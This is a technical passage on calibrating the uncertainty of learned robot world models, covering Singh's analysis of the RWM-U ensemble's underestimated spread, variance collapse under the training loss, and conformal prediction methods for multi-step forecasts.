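Correlated errors also reduce the effective size of a test set. Suppose a tester has ten episodes of 100 steps, with the correlations above. These 1,000 transitions estimate the mean error only about as precisely as 58 independent ones would. They estimate the coverage of 90 per cent intervals about as precisely as 150 independent ones would, because whether an error falls inside its interval is less correlated from step to step than the error itself.

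The standard error of coverage is then about 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.95. A measured coverage of 87 per cent is only 1.2 standard errors below the target, whereas it would be strong evidence of miscalibration with 1,000 independent outcomes.

Cutting the recordings into overlapping windows creates more rows but hardly any new information. Testers can get more realistic error bars by resampling whole episodes or trajectories instead of steps. With very few trajectories, testers can learn little even from this. If one model beats another on all four trajectories, an exact two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, the smallest possible with that many trajectories. If it wins on all ten of ten trajectories, the p-value is about 0.002.

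### The Robotic World Model's uncertainty

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published model over many predicted steps. The Robotic World Model (RWM) is a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. Its follow-up, RWM-U, trains policies inside such a simulator, using an ensemble of five predictors. It subtracts the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of the five mean predictions) from the reward, so that policies avoid states where the predictions differ. A later version of the RWM-U paper describes this uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons".

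The released data consist of ten 20-second episodes of an ANYmal D robot, recorded 50 times a second. Singh tested the model on stretches of 400 steps, using the first 32 to give the model history and the other 368 to test its forecasts. The recordings contain about 6,000 such stretches if overlap is allowed, but Singh counts the sample size as 20, the number of stretches that fit without overlapping.

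Singh used two main measures:

- Coverage at one standard deviation is the fraction of errors smaller than the spread, pooled over trajectories, steps and the 45 state variables. For a calibrated normal distribution it is 68 per cent.
- The error-to-spread ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the mean spread. For a calibrated normal distribution it is 0.80.

After a single step, the released model's error was 8.3 times its spread, and coverage was 16 per cent. Over the first 100 steps, coverage was 4.6 per cent. Coverage here is the share of individual steps that fell within one standard deviation, so the share of whole paths that stayed within it can only be lower.

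One cause is that the software feeds the average of the five predictions back into every member. Suppose member $i$ overestimates the robot's movement by $b_i$ at each step, and let $\bar b$ be the average of these errors. If all members start each step from their average prediction, then after $T$ steps they differ only by their latest errors $b_i, even though the error of the average has grown to $T\bar b$. If each member continues from its own prediction, its error persists along the path, so the differences between members also grow in proportion to $T$.

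When Singh rolled each member out on its own predictions, coverage over the first 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent, and the average error-to-spread ratio moved three quarters of the way to 1 on a logarithmic scale. The improvement is large, but intervals with 33 per cent coverage are still far too narrow.

A second cause is that the members share one recurrent network, or trunk, and differ only in small output layers, so 89 per cent of each member's parameters are shared by all five. If the trunk has lost some information about the state, all five make the same mistake and their spread does not reflect it. Singh trained further ensembles to measure this effect. The table gives their coverage over 100 steps when each member follows its own predictions.

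| Ensemble | Test trajectories | Coverage at one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | 20 | 33% |
| Singh's models, five members with a shared trunk | 20 | 42% |
| Singh's models, three independent members | 20 | 48% |
| Singh's models, five independent members | 4 | 60% |

Independent members did better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing, because the ensemble of five independent members also had 3.5 times as many parameters. When Singh matched the capacity, the remaining gain was too small to measure reliably with four trajectories. Even independent members can make the same error if none of them can represent the true dynamics.

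### A variance that training drives to zero

Each member also predicts its own standard deviation $\sigma$, which should represent noise in the environment. In the released model, $\sigma$ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. RWM-U does not use $\sigma$ in the penalty, so $\sigma$ does not explain the low coverage above.

The training loss explains this collapse. The software draws a sample $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ from the predicted distribution, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and penalises its squared distance from the outcome $y$. On average over the noise,

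$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The loss is smallest at $\sigma = 0$ for any prediction $\mu$, so it favors predictions with no uncertainty and is not a proper scoring rule for the distribution. The logarithmic score does not have this problem.

Singh checked this on artificial data with known noise. The predicted $\sigma$ was 22 times too small under the released loss and 0.98 of the true value under the logarithmic score. The RWM-U paper had interpreted the small $\sigma$ as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but the released loss pushes $\sigma$ towards zero however noisy the environment is.

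### Right ranking, wrong scale

The ensemble's spread was far too small, but it was usually larger where the error was larger. Over the first 100 steps, the Spearman rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, not their size.

Part of this correlation could arise because spread and error both tend to grow with time. Singh therefore tested whether the spread ranked errors better than the number of steps since the forecast began, and it did at every horizon tested from 8 steps onwards. The spread also ranked them better than the size of the model's predicted movement in a test on 70 shorter stretches, but on whole trajectories that comparison was inconclusive under the test Singh had chosen in advance.

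The factor needed to restore coverage rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. A designer can offset a constant error in scale by changing the weight of the penalty, but no single weight would correct an error that grows with the number of steps. A good ranking can still help a policy avoid unreliable predictions, and RWM-U does not claim to provide calibrated intervals.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Lu, Ball and colleagues, reported both Spearman's correlation between uncertainty and model error and Pearson's, which measures how close their relation is to linear. Singh describes this as the same distinction between ranking and scale. But Pearson's correlation, like Spearman's, doesn't change when the uncertainty is multiplied by a positive constant, as Lu and colleagues point out, so it doesn't test whether the uncertainty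 is the right size.

Their results also show that an ensemble's standard deviation can rank errors less accurately when a policy exploits the model. For HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the standard deviation and the squared error was 0.82 on data from other policies, but 0.61 on simulated runs of policies whose rewards the model had greatly overestimated. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 0.79 in both tests.

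Lu and colleagues found that errors along a simulated run did not necessarily build up. They often came in spikes, after which the model's predictions became accurate again. This is compatible with Singh's finding because the two measured different errors. Lu and colleagues loaded each simulated state into the true simulator and checked the next step from there. Singh compared the whole forecast with what the robot had done, so earlier errors carried over. The single-step measure is suited to penalizing unreliable steps, and the whole-forecast measure is suited to predicting where the robot will be after 100 steps.

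### Rescaling by horizon

Since the error in scale grew with the horizon, Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten. Coverage at one standard deviation came within 10 percentage points of the 68 per cent target at every horizon. Coverage at two standard deviations was 84 per cent over the first 100 steps, against a target of 95 per cent. The errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, which a multiplier cannot correct. This failure is more serious for a safety limit, because errors beyond two standard deviations were about three times as common as predicted.

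The correction worked less reliably for models that Singh trained and then tested on unseen episodes. Pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67 per cent, almost exactly on target, but when Singh checked individual trajectories and horizons, only 72 of 180 checks were within the accepted range. Some of that scatter would occur even with a correct multiplier, because errors within a trajectory rise and fall together.

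The evidence comes from one small dataset and one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so the ten test episodes may include its training data. In Singh's own models, testing on training episodes made the spread over 100 steps look better than it was, so the 4.6 per cent figure may be optimistic. Singh trained no policies, so the study does not show how much the wrong scale harms a robot's behaviour.

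### Conformal prediction from one long recording

The conformal methods for whole paths need many exchangeable trajectories. If a robot runs continuously, the designer may have only one long recording, whose steps are not exchangeable. Two approaches from 2026 assume instead that the system is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) calibrates on independent states drawn from the system's long-run distribution. If the starting state is also drawn from that distribution, every later state has the same distribution, and a 90 per cent one-step region therefore has at least 90 per cent coverage at every later time. Changing the policy generally changes the long-run distribution, which then requires a new calibration.

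For forecasts of several steps, they limit how quickly errors can grow:

1. Let $e_h$ be the forecast error after $h$ steps and $S_h$ the error that the model would make in one step from the true state.
2. Suppose the model moves two nearby states apart by a factor of at most $L$ per step. Then $\|e_{h+1}\| \le L\|e_h\| + S_h$.
3. If every one-step error is at most $q$, the error after $k$ steps is at most $q\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1})$.
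4. If each one-step error exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$, the union bound gives all $k$ steps together a probability of at least $1-k\alpha$.

The bound depends heavily on $L$. After 100 steps it is $10q$ for $L = 0.9$, $100q$ for $L = 1$ and about $2{,}600q$ for $L = 1.05$. For 90 per cent coverage of the whole path, $q$ must also be the 99.9 per cent quantile of the one-step errors. The method is therefore useful mainly for short forecasts, or for models in which earlier errors shrink with each step.

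*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) calibrates on the recording itself. Its method, TRACK, gives more weight to past errors that occurred under conditions similar to the present ones. For a path of $H$ steps, it divides the squared error at each step by the recent average for forecasts of that length, and calibrates the mean of these ratios. Small errors can therefore offset a large one. Over 100 steps, the region allows an error at one step up to ten times as large as it would if the errors were spread evenly.

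Each score uses many neighbouring observations, so scores from nearby times share data. He and Yang prove that the resulting error in coverage is at most of order $\sqrt{D/n}$, where $D$ is the number of steps a score spans and $n$ is the number of scores. This is the sampling error expected from about $n/D$ separate windows. No method can do better for every scoring rule with that span, although some rules are easier to calibrate. For coverage within a group of states, their bound is divided by the group's frequency, so it is 50 times larger for a group with a frequency of 2 per cent.

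In one simulation, the noise depended on two inputs. TRACK and adaptive conformal inference both covered about 90 per cent of one-step outcomes overall. Where both inputs were high and the noise was greatest, TRACK covered 89 per cent and adaptive conformal inference covered 71 per cent. TRACK's advantage depends on choosing inputs that distinguish the noisy states and on having enough past data from similar conditions.
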